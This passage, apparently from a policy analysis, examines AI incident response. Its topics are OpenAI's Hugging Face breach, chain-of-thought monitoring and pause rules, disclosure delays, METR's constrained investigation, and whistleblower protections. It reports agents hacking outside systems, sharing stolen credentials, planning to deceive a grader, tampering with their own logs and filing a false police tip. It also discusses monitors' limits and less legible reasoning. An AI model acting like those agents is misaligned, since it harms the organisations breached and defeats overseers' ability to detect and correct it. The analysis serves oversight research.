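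The imbalance between what is known about the agents and what is known about the staff extends beyond OpenAI. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose sorting the causes of such incidents into the agent's design and training, its circumstances, and its errors of understanding or decision. They want developers to keep activity logs that would let investigators test each explanation. These categories and logs all concern the agent, but the aviation scheme that partly inspired their proposal also has levels for supervision and the organization. An investigator would need those levels to explain why people let a test continue. Developers could help by recording each decision not to stop a test, with the reason, when they make it.

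### What OpenAI is changing

OpenAI set out several changes to its handling of incidents, some of which were still plans when it published them.

The company is drawing up severity triggers, which list the behaviours staff must escalate and the response each level of severity requires. The examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which the May team saw. With such a list, a junior employee would not have to persuade anyone that a message board was worth a manager's time. But the examples closely match the last accident, and if the next strange behaviour isn't on the list, someone will again have to argue that it belongs there.

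OpenAI will also name the teams that must join a response, including the relevant security and safety staff. This should make it less likely that one group has information another needs but doesn't share it. But each team still needs a specific person on call, including on weekends, who knows that it is their turn.

New decision rights will specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. The right to approve a restart could matter as much as the right to stop. On 7 July the tests resumed after a repair, while leaders did not know about the message board. Someone who must sign off on a restart has a reason to ask what else the responders found.

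The most specific change concerns alerts from software that monitors a model's actions and its written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most severe alerts page them at any hour, and whoever answers can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

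Of all the changes, this one does the most to remove the need for persuasion, because it reverses the burden of proof. Someone who wanted to halt a test on 27 June would presumably have had to argue for it, whereas now those who want to continue have to make the case. A nervous newcomer with no allies, on a first night shift, can pause a test by remaining unsure for half an hour.

Whether staff must pause depends on what they count as a false alert, though. The responders on 27 June found that the scanning was real, so a strict definition would have required them to pause, but under a looser one they could have closed the alert as expected behavior for a hacking test. The severity triggers would need to rule out the looser definition.

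Frequent alerts would make it more tempting. With the invented figures above, thirty unnecessary pauses a day would cost $600,000, and researchers who kept losing work would press the people on call to reach a conclusion sooner. The company could respond by improving the monitor, or its staff could quietly make a habit of declaring doubtful alerts false.

### Would the new monitoring have prevented the breach?

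OpenAI says that its current monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, it is the best argument in this episode for a technical and procedural fix, because the page would not have depended on anybody's courage or contacts, and the default pause would have given the recipient a reason to act on it.

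The extra day would have mattered because the last stage was so fast. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents extracted the first internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and were sharing live credentials with each other by 05:04. By then, taking half an hour to notify staff and another half-hour for them to think would have been too slow. An alert on 9 or 10 July would have left plenty of time.

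The monitor would plausibly have detected the danger, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated grader. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions, but OpenAI found no case where this altered the logs that its monitors read. A system that reads an agent's stated plans has a great advantage over one that detects only unusual network traffic, because the plans help explain what the traffic is for. The person who receives the alert would then have less to interpret.

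The claim is still a judgement made with hindsight. OpenAI says that studying the incident in detail improved its ability to find the same types of behaviour, but new types would be much harder to recognize. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, and a monitor that paged staff about every test that week would have caught this incident too. A better trial would plant unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour among thousands of ordinary runs, without telling the monitor's builders, and count both the misses and the unnecessary pages. Future models may also be less candid in their reasoning.

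OpenAI got an alert two weeks before the breach, but nobody decided to stop on 27 June. Paging someone on 9 July would therefore have been an improvement mainly because of the rules attached to the page. The monitor and the default pause depend on each other. Together they would probably have stopped this breach, but people would still have the harder job of recognizing dangers that neither the monitor nor the list of triggers covers.

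### Tumbler Ridge and the dispute over a threshold

Some warnings pass the early steps but don't lead to action because people disagree about what the facts require. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, according to the authorities. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned it, but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

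The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. O'Leary's letter confirms the review and its outcome but does not mention a debate, so the evidence for one is still the Journal's reporting. Other outlets summarize that reporting differently on who made the decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management, while Fortune (2026) describes a group of staff who discussed alerting the police and decided against it.

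Lawsuits filed in September go further, alleging that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but were overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral. No court has ruled on the allegations.

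Each version implies a different remedy. If the lawsuits are right, trained investigators understood the danger but lacked the authority to act on it, so the fix would be to give them that authority, or at least the right to appeal. If OpenAI's version is right, the reviewers applied a standard that proved too strict. The company has since loosened its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a weapon and a time. O'Leary says the company would refer the same account today. Under the old criteria, even a very persuasive investigator would have had to argue against the company's own rule.

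Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers see 10,000 comparable accounts a year and that five of the users go on to attack someone. Referring them all would give the police 2,000 reports for every attacker and expose thousands of people who had written something violent but meant nothing by it. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for more openness from AI companies instead of more referrals, partly to protect privacy. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that incidents like this show the danger of letting companies regulate themselves when they could be required to report violent threats.

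Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers misapplied the threshold without seeing what the reviewers read. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province has sued the company in California. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

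After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised to set up direct points of contact with the country's police. People can do this relational work before they need it, so that an investigator with an urgent worry knows whom to call and the officer who answers has some idea of how seriously to take it.

### How long it takes to tell outsiders

In June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The Australian government said the agent had seen no personal information. OpenAI's warning to the government in September went to a general inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament, that can be used to work out where the delays occurred.

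| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds and records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | From 10 September | 9 days |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which may explain much of the first delay. The second delay is harder to excuse because its security team had already documented the incident. The company may have spent those weeks checking facts or arguing about what to disclose, but the published timeline doesn't show which.

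OpenAI's email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. It described a "security vulnerability" an OpenAI model had identified, and the agency first checked whether the vulnerability existed. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026). OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email. A telephone call to a senior security official might have brought the briefing forward by a week or more.

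Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about both the delay and the manner of the notice. Measured in days, the delay was the larger problem. A good contact in Canberra could have saved most of the final nine days, but none of the first 54. Such a contact might also have shortened the middle stage, if people find it easier to pass on bad news to someone they already know. The last stage took place within the government, where the agency's security staff also took time to notice, interpret and report the warning.

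Anthropic faced similar criticism over a smaller incident. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two months include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell anyone, which need different remedies.

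By contrast, when OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. The two security teams were already in touch, and each had evidence the other could recognize. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had seen one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation. Hugging Face had also already announced the breach, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting.

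### What a reporting deadline can fix

Two American states have set deadlines for such reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will allow 72 hours and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

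A deadline, like a published safety framework, gives an employee something to cite when colleagues in legal and communications would rather wait. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, nearly twice California's limit and almost ten times New York's.

That comparison only shows the scale, because it is doubtful that either law would have covered the Medicare breach. An agent reading non-public statistics may not legally count as a critical safety incident. Reports under these laws also go to state officials, so a prompt report in Sacramento would not by itself have alerted anyone in Canberra.

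A time limit can't speed up the earlier steps either. If the clock starts when a company discovers an incident, the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach don't count. Such a rule may even discourage a company from searching old logs, since every discovery creates a new obligation. A very short limit may also force staff to report before they understand what happened. Requiring an initial notice within 72 hours and a fuller account later would reduce that problem.

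Some events fit no legal category. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes one in which AI agents had filled a German wiki. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident was not clearly either. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and said nothing publicly.

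OpenAI has tried to fill this gap voluntarily. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. A voluntary framework can cover odd cases that a law's definitions miss, but the company decides how to apply it and can change it. An employee who thinks a case belongs in the next set of reports may still have to convince the people it would embarrass.

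## What does it take to let outside evaluators in and keep them independent?

A company that discloses its own failures decides which records to show and how to describe them. An outside evaluator, whom the company doesn't employ, can check its account, but usually only if the company agrees. They then have to agree on which questions the evaluator may ask, which data and staff it can have access to, how long it may stay, what the company may cut from the report and whether the evaluator may publish.

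OpenAI negotiated such terms with METR in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR is a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could cause a catastrophe. It sent two of its staff and, under contract, a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms in detail, including some that are awkward for METR.

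METR was already well known to the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists earlier pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Four of these companies had also let METR study their most capable internal models for a risk report in May. The company might not have invited an equally skilled group that lacked this history.

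### What METR wanted and what it got

On 28 July, METR published a general proposal for investigating incidents like this one. The agreement it reached with OpenAI the next day had much narrower terms.

| Subject | METR's general proposal | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | What the agents did, how training produced it and whether the planned fixes would work | Seven questions, none about training or fixes |
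| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Models | Investigators can run every model involved | METR could not run the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations "in some depth" with nine researchers |
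| Training data | Investigators can search it for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

METR accepted in its proposal that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner, so the gap doesn't only reflect what OpenAI refused. OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. Whatever the reason, METR could not rerun the model under different conditions to see what made the behaviour more likely.

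OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope, and almost every transcript it read was from 7 July or later.

US senator Richard Blumenthal later challenged these limits in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive (Blumenthal, 2026). He cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week, and he asked whether it had denied the investigators anything they requested. By then, other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, which the METR investigation had not covered.

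METR had no mandate to ask how people had handled the warnings, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. All seven questions concerned the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. A longer period would have captured more of what the agents did, but it would not have explained why on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June, which was already within the period.

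Six of the questions closely matched ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was sensible because some of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible, but the answer could also shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

### Asking for the right data

Only one visit was planned, but OpenAI invited the team back in early August to clear up questions about the data, and again in mid-August after METR had noted in a draft that the data were incomplete.

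During the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI explained on the second visit that it had found them by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way are useful for studying the attack but can't show how common the behaviour was among agents in general. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board.

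An evaluator on excellent terms with OpenAI but without technical knowledge might have accepted the first set and written a confident report about it. METR knew enough to ask how OpenAI had put the set together. It then needed the company's cooperation to get a better one, because it could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

METR also checked the new set by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that its data included a bit over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. This check made METR less dependent on OpenAI's word, although both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

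The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which they valued at roughly $400,000. They needed it because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and three people could not have read them all. OpenAI raised METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI could have slowed the work greatly by keeping the old limit, without refusing any request for data.

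This help created a less obvious form of dependence. METR was analysing the incident with a model made by the company under investigation, and other copies of that model had taken part in the incident. METR doesn't report any sign that this biased the results, but it warns that it had to defer substantially to its AI analysts, which made errors that the human investigators failed to catch for some time.

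### How the need for access affected the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The two organizations negotiated wording to mark the cuts, and METR opened its report by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the text noted.

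METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft more generally, and METR revised the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

METR says in a footnote that it felt pressure because its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and because it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its "substantive claims and conclusions".

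According to the footnote, METR wanted to keep its own access, which is partly self-interest. It also worried that if one company opened its records and suffered for it, others would investigate in private. That second concern is for the public good, but both motives would push METR toward milder wording. A report can be accurate throughout and still use a mild verb or put an embarrassing fact in a footnote.

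METR's assurance covers the claims and conclusions, which matter most. But METR doesn't identify the judgement calls or describe what it would have written without the pressure, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. They also can't tell how much of the report's praise for OpenAI's openness is courtesy. Some of the praise is clearly deserved, since OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and its researchers made time for interviews during a crisis.

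METR can fairly reply that without good relations there might have been no outside report. The public would then have had only OpenAI's account, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. A slightly softened report with clearly stated caveats is much better than having only the company's account. Disclosing the pressure also counts in METR's favour, because an evaluator that had lost its independence would probably have kept quiet about it.

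If evaluators can work only by invitation, companies may gradually favor those who write gently, even if nobody ever asks them to soften a sentence. The Defense Science Board saw something similar in military red teams that tried to guess what their sponsors wanted to hear. One safeguard would be to give the private draft to a body that neither side depends on, such as a government institute, which could say publicly whether the edits had changed the overall picture.

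### The liaison inside the company

An outside team needs someone inside the company who knows where the records are, can explain how a dataset was made and can find the right people to interview. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. His background was in training language models and monitoring their written reasoning, so he could discuss the evidence as a specialist. Someone with good social skills but no technical background could have arranged the meetings but not answered questions about the data.

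A liaison has to keep the trust of both sides, which can be difficult. Evaluators trust someone who answers quickly and mentions problems they haven't thought to ask about. Lawyers and managers may see the same candour as carelessness with secrets. Suppose an evaluator asks why a dataset begins on a certain day, and the answer involves an unannounced model. The liaison can answer at once and risk breaking a rule, or wait for permission. A two-day wait would use up an entire visit as long as METR's.

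The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety employees, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three replied a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". They say that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood, and that close communication with the outside investigators was essential to building trust.

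Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

The other two cases appear to be different. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. The letter says she had been given this access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three deny being the source of a press leak about OpenAI's less readable models.

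OpenAI rejects their account. It said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

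OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings or said which policies it thinks each person broke. Outsiders don't know what Korbak told METR or whether a manager had approved it. Employers often keep such details private, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence for either side. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since OpenAI could have had clear general rules about confidential information while its rules for this unusual investigation were still changing.

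Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals could make the next liaison more cautious. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak and work as they did before. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff about this. But an employee who has heard only that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR would have reason to refer every question to a lawyer, even if the law might protect against retaliation.

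The problem grows if evaluators stay longer. According to the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. An evaluator working in the building would talk to dozens of engineers, each of whom would sometimes act as an informal liaison. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

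A useful rule would list what employees can share without asking and name someone who must advise on doubtful cases within hours. It would also protect employees who follow that advice. A newcomer with no allies could then answer more questions safely. The rule would do less to help employees recognize which fact an evaluator has missed, or to make them willing to point it out.

### Would a legal right of access replace negotiation?

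Blumenthal argued that the limits on METR's work showed the need for mandatory independent audits. Several existing or proposed arrangements would make outside evaluation more regular, but they differ in whether a company can refuse.

| Arrangement | When outsiders come in | Can the company refuse? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal | After a serious incident | Yes | Partly tried at OpenAI |
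| US air accident investigation | After an accident | No | Long established |
| Illinois audit law | Every year | No | Audits start in 2028 |
| White House deadline | After the company hires an auditor, by 31 December 2026 | Yes | Voluntary pledge |
| SAFE AI Act | Before a model is deployed, inside or outside the company | No, if Congress passes it | Discussion draft |

#### Accident investigators

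The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents whether or not an airline wants it to. It can examine wreckage, demand records, compel witnesses to testify and publish its findings. An investigator of AI companies with similar powers would not have needed OpenAI's consent to ask about the safeguards or the staff's decisions, and would have had no reason to fear not being invited back.

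Aviation investigators still need companies to cooperate, even though they have compulsory powers. The NTSB invites airlines and manufacturers to join its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but it doesn't let them send lawyers, and it writes the final analysis itself. The companies can still try to steer the investigation towards an explanation that suits them, so the investigators need enough technical knowledge to resist.

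US law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. No similar protection seems to have covered METR's report. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI has since faced a class action over the Hugging Face breach. Employees who expect lawsuits may tell investigators less. If a law compelled AI companies to give interviews but didn't address this fear, investigators might get shorter answers than METR got from volunteers.

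A proper investigation also takes longer than the six days METR had. The Columbia board, which NASA itself convened, worked for nearly seven months. A fatal accident justified a larger effort. But much of what the board learned about the ignored requests for photographs came from asking employees about who had spoken to whom, whereas METR's questions were about the agents.

#### Regular audits

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit can check whether a company follows its stated procedures before anything goes wrong. Investigating an incident is a different task, and an auditor who visits each spring may not see the evidence from a July incident while it is fresh.

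Requiring a company to undergo an audit gives an evaluator access, but someone still has to choose the evaluator, pay for the work and decide what counts as enough data. If the company does all three, an auditor who wants next year's contract has the same reason to be tactful that METR had, plus a financial one. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors itself, or by fixing the length of their contracts so that they couldn't lose a renewal over a harsh report.

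#### The White House deadline

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House agreement that included outside evaluation and review by an independent committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force had since set deadlines, including 31 December for the companies to hire an external auditor.

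The AI labs' commitments to hire auditors remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies must also form an internal safety monitoring team and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, so an auditor hired on time may start work before there are standards to audit against.

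Semafor first reported the dates on 3 December, which left four weeks for any company that hadn't already started looking for an auditor. Such a company would probably choose one it already knows, because it would have little time to check a stranger's competence or agree on confidentiality. The deadline may therefore produce more outside evaluation while making existing relationships more important. The value of that evaluation depends on contracts that may stay private, especially on the terms covering what auditors can see and publish.

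#### Evaluators who stay

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Two other bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations instead. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. They reported in November that California's latest proposals also included independent monitors in AI companies.

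Government evaluators would not need a company's approval to keep their jobs. They would stay long enough to hear about problems informally, and could follow up a warning without negotiating another visit. They might also become friends with the people they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits this risk by moving them to another site after at most seven years. AI evaluators might need to move much sooner, although they would lose some of the knowledge and contacts that made them useful each time.

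Finding enough outside evaluators may be harder than giving them a right of access. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report on California's SB 53 by a large group of policy researchers, concludes that the state will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. One of the report's writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, which shows how small the field is. Balesni and Wang had also moved to developers, he from the outside evaluator Apollo Research and she from the British government's AI Security Institute. People who make this move bring useful knowledge with them, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day has another reason to soften criticism of it.

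A legal right to records is also less useful if the records become harder to interpret. METR's investigation relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Blumenthal noted that OpenAI had described its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as less monitorable, and that safety researchers feared technical changes could make similar investigations harder. An evaluator of such a model would need better technical tools and would depend even more on engineers willing to explain how it worked.

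## What does a whistleblower need besides evidence?

Outside evaluators need a company's consent to see its records, but employees see many of them in the course of their work. They often turn to whistleblowing after ordinary escalation has failed or when it seems too risky to try. Besides good evidence, they need someone who understands the report and has the power to act on it, and they may also need a lawyer, some savings and a way to stay employed.

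### Reporter, recipient, investigator and adviser

A whistleblowing case usually involves four roles, though one person may fill two of them.

| Role | What the person has to know | What depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | What the evidence shows, and whether it has an innocent explanation | Believing that someone will act and will keep the reporter's name confidential |
| Recipient | Enough to recognize a serious report and choose who should examine it | Getting people to come forward at all |
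| Investigator | Enough to test a technical claim and ask for the right records | Persuading witnesses to talk |
| Lawyer or adviser | Employment, contract and trade secret law | Hearing the whole story, including the client's own part in it |

The investigator needs the most technical skill. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies in late 2025, one said that its whistleblowing staff included AI experts, and another said that its investigators could consult the company's experts in confidence. Experts consulted this way can judge the evidence, but they may work alongside the people under investigation.

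A whistleblower can get good legal advice and still not know whether a test result is alarming, because lawyers seldom have the technical knowledge to judge it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in 2024, tries to help with a service called Third Opinion. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), insiders can use it to ask independent technical experts anonymous questions without revealing confidential information. But without the confidential details, a question may be too general for an expert to answer well.

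Besides giving advice, AIWI presses companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and lobbies for stronger laws, so it has a reason to stress what goes wrong.

### Thirty famous cases

Few researchers have studied whistleblowers systematically, partly because many whistleblowers stay anonymous. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 notable cases from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, reading interviews, press reports and academic work.

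| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The first report went to someone inside the organization | 50% |
| The last report went to someone outside it | At least 83% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

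The lower figure in each range counts only the cases where Beri and Baker found clear evidence, and the higher one adds those where they couldn't tell. The figures without a range are also imprecise because the sample is small. By a standard approximation, 15 internal first reports out of 30 are compatible with a true share from about a third to two thirds.

In 12 of the 17 cases that Beri and Baker could judge, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, although whistleblowers have an obvious reason to say so, which the researchers tried to allow for. At least ten also seemed to have a grudge, so a recipient who dismisses a report because the whistleblower is bitter may be dismissing a true one.

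The sample is seriously biased, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because it contains only famous whistleblowers whose reports had some effect. Suppose that 1,000 employees each report a danger to a manager. The managers fix 900 of the problems, 80 employees give up, and 20 go to a regulator or a newspaper. A list of famous cases would draw on those 20, so everyone on it would have ended by reporting externally, although only 2% of the 1,000 employees did. Retaliation could also look more common than it is, because a dismissal is more newsworthy than a fixed problem.

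The figure for anonymity is probably too low, because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. All four who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it. The move from internal to external recipients is a more reliable finding, since Beri and Baker cite an earlier study that also found it and didn't have the same bias towards fame.

### Is it safer to report inside the company?

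AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and rewards people who report violations. Of the successful whistleblowers in 2021, 75% had reported internally first, but internal reporters made up 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who went straight to the SEC (19 to 1 among the retaliation cases, against 3 to 1 among all reporters).

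The two figures probably describe different populations, so the true ratio could be quite different. But a gap in this direction is easy to explain, because an employer can retaliate only against someone it suspects, and an internal report often reveals who made it. Employees who report only internally also have less legal protection in financial cases. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main federal law against retaliation for securities whistleblowing, covers only employees who have reported to the SEC. Few engineers would know this without asking a lawyer.

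Government rewards give people another reason to skip internal reporting. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, the US Justice Department gives credit only for information it doesn't already have. An employee who warns the company first may lose the reward if the company then reports itself. Beri and Baker nevertheless favour rewards for AI whistleblowers, because people with very well-paid jobs have a lot to lose.

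Internal hotlines can still be worth having. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that American companies whose staff made more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer scandals. But the result fits Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital units had more detected errors. An unused hotline is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe, particularly if its teams lack psychological safety.

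### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company for life, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that the terms also forbade people to mention that they had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. According to AIWI, he put about $2 million at risk, 85% of his family's net worth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI apologized and promised to remove the provisions. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits press coverage for this change and notes that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. His refusal worked because he could bear the possible loss and journalists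 took an interest, even though he had no secret document proving a crime.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". TechRepublic lists its four demands:

- companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism;
- employees should have an anonymous way to take concerns to the company, regulators or independent organizations;
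- companies should support open criticism, with allowances for trade secrets;
- companies should not retaliate.

Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that he was concerned the agreements might be stopping employees from talking to regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never barred such disclosures. That October, it became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy.

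OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey that its agreements no longer forbid criticism, except where an employee and the company have each promised not to disparage the other. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit what people say in public, but not what they tell regulators.

### Who receives reports at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which the company revised in January, separates misconduct from what it calls AI safety concerns.

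| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional breaches of AI safety policy | Non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, unsafe model behaviour, gaps in red teaming |
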